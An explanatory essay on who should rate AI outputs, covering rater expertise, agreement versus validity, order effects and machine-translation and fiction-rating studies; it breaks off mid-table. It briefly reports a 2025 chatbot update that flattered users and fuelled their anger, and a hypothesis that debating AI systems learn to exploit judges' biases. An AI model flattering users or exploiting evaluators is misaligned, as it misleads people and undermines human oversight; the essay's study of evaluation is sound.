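# Who Should Evaluate AI Outputs: Rater Expertise and Order Effects

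## What human raters do for AI systems, and why the choice of rater matters

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people read what an AI system has produced, such as a translation or a piece of medical advice, and record how good it is. A rater is anyone who does this, whatever their training. Some raters are experts, with professional training or long practice in the subject. Others are crowd workers, recruited by researchers through online labour platforms without requiring training in the subject. A great many are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

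Ratings of AI outputs depend on who gives them. For example, professional translators and crowd workers have ranked the same translation systems in different orders. Ratings can also depend on what the rater read just before. Both effects matter because AI developers rely heavily on these ratings.

### Where the verdicts go

Much of the demand for human raters comes from training. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and the developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to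 write a good one. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the other one. Human labels are also used in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. According to *REALM* (2026), most teams merge these labels by majority vote and discard the record of who gave which, so a careful rater and a careless one count the same.

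Some benchmarks also rely on human raters. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models work from 44 occupations, then asked professionals in the same occupation to compare the results with a human professional's version of the same job. The evaluation was blind, so raters weren't told who or what had produced each version, though some could probably guess because one model occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human version in 47.6% of comparisons.

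Human verdicts also help to decide whether a model is released. In April 2025, a small test group of users liked an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who design model behaviour and talk to each new model before launch, thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people and fuelled their anger. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had also gone into training the update, so users' preferences helped both to shape the model and to approve it. However, the experts had worried about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing had explicitly named sycophancy as the fault.

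Finally, people are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model to grade outputs and human raters to check the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. On the narrower yes/no question of whether a chatbot's reply broke a given rule, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between the grader and people and 88.9% between people. These checks treat the human verdict as the standard, so if the human raters share a mistake, a grader that repeats it will pass.

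AI companies now pay a lot for professional raters. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) explains the demand in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". A computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so companies pay professionals to explain what makes the work good.

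### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a child asks two chatbots why the Moon has phases. Answer A is fluent and confident but wrong: "The Moon has phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it. As the shadow moves across, we see a crescent, then a half, then a full Moon." The Moon actually has phases because the Sun always lights half of it and we see that half from a changing angle. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses. Answer B is right but hesitant: "I think it depends on where the Moon is. The Sun lights half of it, and we see different amounts of that half."

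The table gives invented verdicts from two raters, one of whom believes the shadow story.

| Format | What the rater records | Rater who believes the shadow story | Astronomy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | One score for A, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of A and B is better, and by how much | A, by a lot | B, by a little |
| Rubric | Points for A on each written criterion: "says that our angle of view changes" (0–2), "suits a ten-year-old" (0–2) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
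| Error marking | Yes or no for each type of error in A | Factual error: no | Factual error: yes |

The two raters agree only when they use the rubric, because the person who wrote it has already supplied the astronomy. This is much of the appeal of rubrics, but also their weakness. If that person had believed the shadow story, both raters would have given full marks to A.

Training usually relies on comparisons. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point version that rules out ties. The researchers who used the eight-point scale reduced each rating to a choice of A or B before training the reward model, discarding how strongly the rater preferred one over the other.

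The format also affects which faults count. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and another group mark the same outputs for ten types of error. They estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and much more than factual errors or inconsistencies with the source material did. A single score can therefore hide the fault that answer A has.

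Error marking does not fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. People seem to form a general impression first and then find errors to match it.

### Three things that pass for expertise

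People who call a rater an expert may mean any of three things. The first is knowledge of the subject, such as knowing what causes the phases of the Moon. The second is skill at judging, such as noticing that a confident sentence needs checking, or not letting a dislike of the style affect the verdict on the content. The third is familiarity with the rating scheme, such as knowing that a 3 on a particular scale means "usable after editing". A professor of astronomy may have only the first, while a crowd worker with two years of rating experience may have the third and some of the second but still believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases.

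Recruiters screen for these three to different degrees. The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks had at least four years in their occupation (fourteen on average) and had to get through an interview, training and a quiz. These requirements test knowledge well and the scheme to some extent. *PLLuM* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, used a trial rating task to screen outside applicants. From 70 applications, it selected people whose ratings matched a gold standard (verdicts the organisers had settled beforehand), who could justify their ratings clearly, and who showed awareness of the domain. Those criteria come closer to testing all three.

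Published research makes it hard to tell the three apart. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave some information about the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%, and they released the guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate models documented their raters less fully than papers that used people to build datasets. *Who Annotates in NLP?* notes that raters may have been trained even when a paper doesn't mention it. Still, a reader who learns that "experts" preferred one model usually cannot find out whether those experts had practised the task.

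### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have argued about expert judgement for decades, and two of the leading opponents ended up largely agreeing. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition works remarkably well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition:

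- The environment must be regular. It has to offer valid cues, signs that really do go with the thing the professional is judging, even if the professional cannot name them.
- The professional must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant had an infection before the blood test came back positive, because sick infants show early signs and nurses soon find out which infants were sick. Stock pickers fail the first condition because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In a related handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

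A rater who is skilled at one task may be less skilled at another, because expertise is usually what Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated". For example, auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. A rater's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

Rating code or arithmetic meets the two conditions, because the cues are good and errors soon become apparent. There is more reason to doubt that rating prose and advice does. When a person writes confidently and fluently, that is at least some evidence that they know the subject. A language model can write the same way whether or not the content is correct, so a cue that raters have learned from a lifetime of reading other people's writing may mislead them. Different models also write, and presumably fail, in different ways,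 so what a rater learns about one may not apply to the next.

Feedback is the weaker point, because raters usually submit a verdict and move on without finding out whether it was right. 凤凰网 follows one worker, under the pseudonym Katya, whose first project was to write ideal answers and the criteria for judging them. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and the managers stopped the work after two days. The feedback raters do get is mostly about whether they matched the gold standard or their colleagues. This teaches them something real if the gold standard is right, but if it is wrong, they are in what Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call a "wicked" environment, where experience breeds false intuitions. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who checked his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid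 by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true.

A cardiologist who rates a chatbot's advice has intuitions that were corrected by years of treating patients. Those years did not include practice at spotting plausible mistakes in machine-written text, and how much of the skill carries over is an open question. The two conditions concern intuition, the judgments that come to mind without deliberation, so they matter most when raters give hundreds of fast ratings. They matter less when raters have time to reason or check facts. The GDPval raters spent over an hour on each comparison and wrote out their reasons, and someone who looks up a drug dose does not need an intuition about it.

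### Agreement is not validity

Researchers want raters' verdicts to be valid, meaning that they measure the quality they are meant to measure. But the true quality of an output is often unknown, so researchers tend to report inter-rater agreement instead, which is how consistently raters give the same output the same verdict. Raters can agree with each other even when their verdicts measure something else.

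Suppose two raters grade ten answers about why the Moon has phases. Five answers confidently but wrongly attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow, and the other five are hesitant but correct. Both raters learned the shadow explanation at school, so they mark the confident answers "correct" and the hesitant ones "incorrect". They agree on all ten answers, but all twenty of their verdicts are wrong.

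Better statistics do not expose the problem. Chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, measures how far raters agree beyond what they would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each Moon rater says "correct" half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, a perfect score.

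Correcting for chance is still worthwhile because raw percentages overstate agreement. If two raters each call 90% of answers fine at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), with a kappa of zero. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' own labelling, some categories had high percentage agreement but low chance-corrected agreement because nearly every paper got the same label.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from differences between raters and noise. An ICC can describe one rater or the average of several, so it helps to check which is reported. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, for the average of nine human raters. The corresponding figure for a single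 rater works out to about 0.96 or 0.97, which is still very high.

The Moon example is artificial, but Hosking and colleagues found a milder version with real crowd workers. On a chance-corrected measure, agreement ran from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which the authors considered good. They then had models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers had missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the tone was assertive. (The authors were checking their own hypothesis, so their labels are not a neutral yardstick, as they concede.)

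Agreement among automatic graders can also make labels seem more reliable than they are. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared human and model raters on 90 items. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6, while the two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, agreed at only 0.17.

Low agreement can come from the question being asked rather than from bad raters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies from chatbots. They agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) and much less on whether it endorsed the user's view (kappa 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The raters and replies were the same for both questions, so the difference must come largely from the question.

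### Errors that come from order

Raters can also share a mistake because they all saw the same things in the same order. An order effect is any change in a judgement caused by the order of the material. The two main forms are position effects and sequence effects. A position effect occurs within one comparison, when an answer gains an advantage or a handicap from being on the left or coming first. A sequence effect occurs across items, when earlier items change the rating of later ones. After five incoherent answers, for example, answer A may look like a 5. Psychologists call this contrast, because the rating moves away from what came before. Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which a run of poor answers lowers the next rating.

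The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the raters see A first and half see B first. Position effects then favour neither answer in the total, though they still affect each individual verdict. Without counterbalancing, an order effect can raise agreement while lowering validity, because it biases every verdict in the same direction.

### How good are people as judges?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), writing from OpenAI, discussed AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. They pointed out that if developers teach a system human values by asking people questions, the result depends on how well people answer. They thought this called for experiments on people, which machine-learning researchers were poorly equipped to run.

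Their main case was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge names the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone can still recognise it once an opponent has exposed the flaws in the wrong one. Whether this works depends on the judge, and four of their questions apply to raters of any kind:

- How skilled are people as judges by default, if one picks them at random and gives them no training?
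- Can anyone tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the right answers?
- Does the ability carry over from one subject to another?
- Can training improve it?

They distinguished expertise in a subject from skill at weighing arguments. They noted that the expertise often fails to transfer, but the skill might. They also cited evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts.

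On the first question, Irving and Askell offered a threshold hypothesis. If the judge in a debate is above some level of ability, honest arguments win and the judge's errors shrink; below that level, the systems learn to exploit the judge's biases and the errors grow. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes a similar threshold for majority voting. Nine independent raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the figure drops to about 27%. Adding raters helps only if each is right more than half the time. For debate, Irving and Askell called the threshold "only intuition", and allowed that it might differ for every question, or that the zone between success and failure might be very wide.

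Irving and Askell's other conjecture was that it might be possible to find or train "superjudges", similar in quality to the "superforecasters" found by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters were amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters too, and the gain was still there a year or two later. Irving and Askell had no data showing that superjudges exist.

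The researchers had only a few informal trials with human debaters. In one, two computer scientists debated a technical question, one of them lying, and the layperson who watched the debate sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge who read the transcript got the answer right. The researchers did not count either trial as real data. For proper experiments, they proposed starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, because experimenters can't otherwise measure whether a judge is good.

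## Professional translators and crowd workers rating machine translation

People have graded machine translation since at least 1966, when the ALPAC report to the US government scored it for intelligibility and fidelity to the original. Since 2006 much of the grading has happened at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups and companies translate the same texts and people score the results. WMT has often relied on researchers and crowd workers because of its budget. The translations remain available, so other researchers can give them to different raters and see whether the ratings change.

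### The same translations, rated again

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, did this with news translations from the 2020 competition. They used 1,418 segments (of one or a few sentences each) translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. In each direction they chose ten "systems", which included three human translations into German and two into English. One of the German human translations, Human-P, was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures.

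The researchers already had the competition's own ratings, and they collected three more sets.

| Ratings | Who gave them | Ratings per segment | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, into German | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 | Score from 0 to 100 against the English source |
| Original, into English | 115 crowd workers | 0.86 | Score from 0 to 100 against a human translation |
| Crowd scale | 276 crowd workers (German), 70 (English) | 1 | Score from 0 to 6 |
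| Professional scale | 6 professional translators per direction | 3 | Score from 0 to 6 |
| Error marking | 6 other professional translators per direction | 3 | Mark and classify every error |

The original figures are below 1 because some ratings failed the organisers' quality checks. The professionals worked blind, and each saw the documents and systems in a different random order, so no system could benefit much from its position in the order.

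The error marking followed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two EU research projects. The rater highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and decides how severe it is. A major error may mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does no damage to the meaning. Freitag and colleagues then added up penalty points, so a lower score is better:

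| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Non-translation (too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors) | 25 |

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The museum, which closed for repairs in March, will reopen on Tuesday", and a system produces "The museum, which closed for repairs in May will open itself again on Tuesday." The wrong month is a major error and scores 5, the awkward "open itself again" scores 1, and the missing comma after "May" is a minor punctuation error and scores 0.1, for a total of 6.1. If a second rater marks the same errors but a third misses the wrong month, the third rater's total is 1.1. The segment's score is the average of the three totals, about 4.4.

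A translation with nothing wrong except the month would score 5 and read perfectly well. A rater has to check the Chinese to notice.

The weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. They did not test whether readers mind a mistranslation five times as much as a clumsy phrase. They also asked raters to mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25.

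### Human translations move from the bottom to the top

The rankings changed a great deal. The table gives the positions of six of the translations.

| Translation | Original ratings | Crowd scale | Professional scale | Error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-A, into German | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P, into German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine), into German | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Human-B, into English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
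| THUNLP (machine), into English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi (machine), into English | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the original ratings, a human translation came last in both directions. Human-P ranked tenth of ten into German, and Human-B ranked ninth of nine into English, where the other human translation had no original rating. The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, both on the scale and when marking errors. In the error marking, the three human translations into German averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02.

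Researchers and translators ranked Human-P tenth, while crowd workers using the 0–6 scale ranked it fifth. The largest reversal was therefore not a case of experts overruling the crowd.

Crowd workers ranked Human-B last for Chinese-to-English translations, but their task may partly explain this. They compared each output with another human translation rather than with the Chinese source. Earlier researchers had warned that this method can penalise a correct translation for being worded differently from the reference. The two groups of crowd workers also disagreed with each other, with one ranking DiDi second and the other ninth.

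### Separating the rater from the method

The 0–6 scale allows the fairest comparison of the raters because crowd workers and professionals both used it on the same translations. For translations into German, the crowd workers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide.

The professionals scored the best human translation into German only 0.15 points lower than the crowd workers did, but they scored every machine translation system more than a full point lower. A generally stricter group would have marked everything down by a similar amount, so the professionals seem to have seen faults in the machine output that the crowd workers missed. The same pattern appears more weakly in translations into English.

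Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to check. This would explain the scores for Human-P, a translation that linguists worded as far from the obvious as they could. Crowd workers rated it 0.07 points below the best machine system, while professional translators rated it 0.37 points above.

The remaining difference between the groups is that the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one, so the crowd averages are noisier. Noise can change the order of ten systems whose scores are within half a point of each other. But extra ratings make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, so they can't explain why the professionals scored the machines so much lower.

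The professionals who used the scale and those who marked errors were different people, but they ranked the systems almost identically. Two neighbouring systems swapped places in the ranking for translation into German, and the only difference for translation into English was that error marking broke a tie. The choice of rater therefore mattered far more than the choice of method for ranking these systems.

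The two professional methods agreed only moderately on individual segments, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Averaging over a thousand or more segments hides a lot of this disagreement. Freitag and colleagues thought the simple scale was good enough for a competition like WMT when professionals did the rating, but they recommended error marking for systems that are closer in quality, such as two versions of the same system during development.

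The professionals also differed from one another. Among those marking errors in translations into English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. These differences had little effect on the ranking because each rater judged all ten systems on the same documents, so a strict rater was strict with every system.

### Automatic metrics that beat the original raters

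WMT also runs a contest for automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation, usually by comparing it with a human translation. Organisers had judged the metrics by how well they matched the human scores. Freitag and colleagues used the professionals' error marking as the standard instead, and found that almost every metric matched it better than WMT's original human scores did. Even chrF, which only counts the character sequences that an output shares with a reference translation, reached a correlation of 0.8 for translation into German. For translation into English, the original crowd ratings correlated negatively with the error marking, so they tended to favour the systems that the professionals rated worse.

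The paper's headline claim is that metrics can outperform crowd workers, but for German the raters they outperformed were again researchers and translators. The metrics also did well only when ranking machine systems against each other. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations, the metrics' average correlation with the error marking fell from 0.64 to 0.12 into German and from 0.44 to 0.16 into English. Most metrics did not rank the human translations above the machine translations, even though the human ones were better.

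### Had machines caught up with human translators?

These results added to a dispute that was already several years old. In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Critics, including Antonio Toral and Samuel Läubli, replied that professional translators could still tell machine translations from human ones where crowd workers could not, and that raters needed to see whole documents.

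Poor rating can support claims of parity, because raters who can't see a difference between human and machine translations score them equally. On the 0–6 scale, the crowd workers' averages for all ten translations into English fell within 0.28 points of each other, which looks like parity. But Freitag and colleagues' professionals gave the machine translations about 1.5 times as many penalty points as the human translations in that direction, and 2.9 times as many into German. Mistranslated words and phrases made up most of the gap. The human translators were more likely to add things that the source did not say in both directions, and they also lost more points for omissions and spelling when translating into English.

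The rating method still affected the ranking. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, re-examined English-to-German translations from the 2023 competition. Professionals who marked errors had ranked the human translation clearly first, while raters who gave only an overall score had put it in the second tier. Most of the errors the professionals marked in the human translation concerned fluency and style, and Kocmi and colleagues think overall scores may be more sensitive to those. They explicitly assume that the human translation should rank first, which is debatable because human translations also vary in quality. Of the German ones in the 2020 set, the worst had nearly twice the penalty points of the best.

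Kocmi and colleagues propose Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter form of error marking. The rater marks each error as major or minor, without assigning a category, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The next study targets ESA because WMT adopted it.

### Thirteen linguists and a slower look

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, suspected that WMT's raters were working too fast to notice the subtle errors of newer systems. They took English-to-Russian output from the 2024 competition, choosing the human translation and seven of the best machines. With 497 segments from each, this gave 3,976 segment–system pairs. They compared three groups of raters:

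- The campaign raters had already rated the translations for WMT using ESA.
- The in-house raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English. They did not need a degree or any experience in translation. They also used ESA, with extra examples of major and minor errors in the guidelines.
- The linguists were 13 professional translators with relevant degrees and substantial experience, who had passed an editing test and an interview. They used a new protocol called RATE, which has a short list of error categories, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy (is the meaning right?) and fluency (does it read naturally?).

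| | Campaign raters | In-house raters | Linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment per system | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Distinct groups of systems, by error score | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The 34-second figure may not be a timing of the Russian campaign raters. Kocmi and colleagues measured the same figure for people rating English to German in their own trial. For the 2025 competition, a comparable figure for English to Russian was about 68 seconds. The campaign raters were probably much faster than the linguists in either case, but the elevenfold gap that Popov and colleagues report could be too large.

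The last two rows show how many systems the campaign raters and the linguists could each tell apart. Systems belong to the same group if their scores do not differ significantly. The campaign raters' overall scores put seven of the eight systems in one group, while the linguists' error scores separated all eight.

The linguists could separate the systems without ranking them correctly. A rater who firmly dislikes a harmless phrase, for example, would also separate the systems that use it from those that don't. The linguists' rankings also differed by measure. Their overall scores put the human translation first, while their error scores put it third, behind two machine systems.

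The separate scores for accuracy and fluency explain much of the conflict. On accuracy, the linguists ranked Dubformer, a commercial system, first with 83.7 out of 100, followed by Claude 3.5 with 82.4 and the human translation with 80.8. On fluency, the human translation led with 87.1, and Claude 3.5 came fifth with 78.8. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may have overtaken people in accuracy but still lag in fluency. In 2020 the pattern was the reverse, and machines lost most of their points on accuracy. However, the two results are for different languages, and the Russian one rests on a single human translation, so a more careful translator might have scored highest on both measures.

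Whether machine translation matches human translation therefore depends on how one weighs meaning against style. When Popov and colleagues simply added up the severity of all errors, the human translation, Dubformer and Claude 3.5 were statistically tied.

Five of the paper's six authors worked for Yandex, whose translation system was one of the eight. They argue that existing methods give too little weight to fluency, and Yandex's system did better on fluency (third) than on accuracy (sixth). However, the linguists ranked it fifth overall, as the campaign raters had, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The annotations are public, so anyone can recalculate the results.

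### Does selecting raters matter more than the protocol?

Popov and colleagues argue that rater selection "may be even more critical than the evaluation methodology itself". Their main evidence is that the in-house raters marked five times as many errors as the campaign raters, using nearly the same protocol.

This shows that something besides the protocol matters a great deal. But it is poor evidence for selecting expert translators, because the in-house raters did not have to be translators. Their English had been tested, and they had more examples to follow and, it seems, more time. Any of these could account for a good part of the increase from 0.65 to 3.34 errors.

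The difference between the in-house raters and the linguists is just as hard to interpret, because the linguists had better qualifications, different training, twice the hourly pay, more time and a different protocol. They found only slightly more major errors, 1.74 per segment against 1.68, and most of the extra errors they found were minor. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal experiment would have the same people use every protocol, but say they could not afford it.

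In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators use three protocols: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The rankings of systems stayed stable across protocols, but raters marked errors far more consistently when they saw two translations together. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same error, raters marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw one translation at a time, and 67% of the time if they saw the two together. Agreement about which of two segments was better stayed low under all three protocols, with a chance-corrected alpha between 0.22 and 0.36. One rater marked so many more errors than the others that the researchers excluded every segment that person had worked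 on, which cut the Chinese set from 377 segments to 220.

Kocmi and colleagues kept the protocol and changed the raters. They hired ten professionals with MQM experience to repeat the error marking from the 2023 competition. The new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original professionals had marked 3.37 in the same translations, a sixfold difference between groups with similar qualifications on paper. The two groups still put 74 of the 78 possible pairs of systems in the same order.

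These studies support part of Popov and colleagues' claim. The number of errors that raters mark depends heavily on who they are and how they work, and it varies even among professionals. The ranking of systems varies much less, at least among raters who know both languages and look for specific errors. Raters who mark seven times as many errors may therefore add little to a competition that only needs a ranking, but they may be very useful to a developer who wants to know what to repair, provided the errors are real.

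### Are the extra errors real?

Popov and colleagues found that the linguists had marked 90% of the errors that the campaign raters found, while the campaign raters had marked only 21% of the linguists' errors. This suggests the linguists found most of the same errors and many more, but people who mark more text will also overlap with others more often by chance. The linguists also did not mark about a third of what the in-house raters had called errors, so either one group was wrong or the judgments were partly a matter of taste.

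Kocmi and colleagues tested this more firmly by planting errors themselves, replacing part of a translation with random words. The experienced MQM professionals marked the random words 76% of the time. The translators and bilingual speakers using ESA marked them 56% of the time, although they usually lowered the overall score. Low error counts can therefore mean missed errors. The professionals were not very consistent either. When they repeated the task two months later, their error markings overlapped with their earlier ones in only about 30% of cases.

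*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Yandex, gives the most direct comparison of experts and non-experts. Linguists and non-experts used the same RATE protocol and training materials on 600 English-to-Russian translations. The study treated the marks of two linguists as the standard and scored everyone else against each of them in turn. A mark counted as confirmed if it overlapped one of that linguist's marks by at least one character.

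| Rater | Share of the linguists' errors found | Share of the rater's own marks confirmed | Share of the linguists' serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| Non-experts, comparing translations side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| WMT campaign raters (using ESA) | 12.3% | 61.9% | 26.6% |

The experts' advantage is smaller when both groups follow the same protocol. Non-experts found somewhat fewer of the errors, but linguists confirmed a slightly larger share of the ones non-experts marked. The linguists took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the non-experts took 5, so this comparison does not isolate expertise. The experts had a clearer lead in judging which of two translations was better. A third linguist agreed with the other linguists' error scores 75.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the non-experts.

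The linguists confirmed fewer than half of each other's marks, which is a strong reason not to treat every mark as a real error. The largest category was fluency, where translators may disagree about whether a Russian phrase is awkward or normal. The campaign raters marked much less, but their marks were more likely to match a linguist's. This caution also meant that they missed nearly three-quarters of the errors that linguists considered serious.

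By this standard, automatic graders now match the experts too. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues combined the error reports of three language models and found 60.3% of the errors that linguists had marked, with 45.8% of the models' marks confirmed. Checking 10,000 segments costs about $48,900 with a linguist and about $1,700 with the models. The models' lead over a linguist depends on how closely two marks must line up to count as the same error, and a linguist was still better at predicting which translation would get the better error score from another linguist.

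## Trained writers and general readers comparing AI and human prose

When trained writers and general readers disagree about a piece of fiction, it is harder to say that either group is wrong than it would be with a translation, which raters can check against the source. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a large disagreement of this kind. The study tested whether AI imitations of well-known authors could compete with human writing, which matters in copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Both groups compared the same pairs of texts, making 10,920 judgements in total.

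### Imitating fifty authors

The 28 trained readers came mostly from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Most were still students, though several later won major fellowships or signed book contracts. The 516 general readers were crowd workers born in the US or the UK who had college degrees but no special training in writing.

The trained readers also wrote the human texts. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage by the author. The writer then wrote their own version of the passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, for $75 a text and with no time limit.

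The AI texts came from two methods:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions as the writers. Each model wrote one text per author, which gave 150 pairs of one human and one AI text.
- **Fine-tuning.** For 30 living authors, the researchers bought the author's books, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. Each copy wrote one text, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations, for 90 pairs.

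Three trained readers judged each pair, none of whom had written its human text. Nineteen general readers also judged each pair with a prompted text, and 21 judged each pair with a fine-tuned one. For quality, readers chose the better-written text. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the text closer to it. The evaluation was blind, and the researchers randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left.

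Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes graduate students as preferring AI imitations of famous authors "to the writers themselves", but they actually preferred them to other students' imitations. The comparison did not include the famous authors' own passages, which readers might have recognised or found online.

### Opposite verdicts on the prompted texts

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI text with the odds of choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text with probability $p$, they choose the human one with probability $1-p$, so

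$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

When judging the quality of prompted texts, the trained readers chose the AI text 27% of the time. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.133, whose square root, 0.365, is the odds of their choosing the AI text over the human one. The paper calls ratios of this size a six- to eightfold preference for human writing, but the trained readers chose the human text only about 2.7 times as often as the AI text.

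| Readers | Question | Prompted AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
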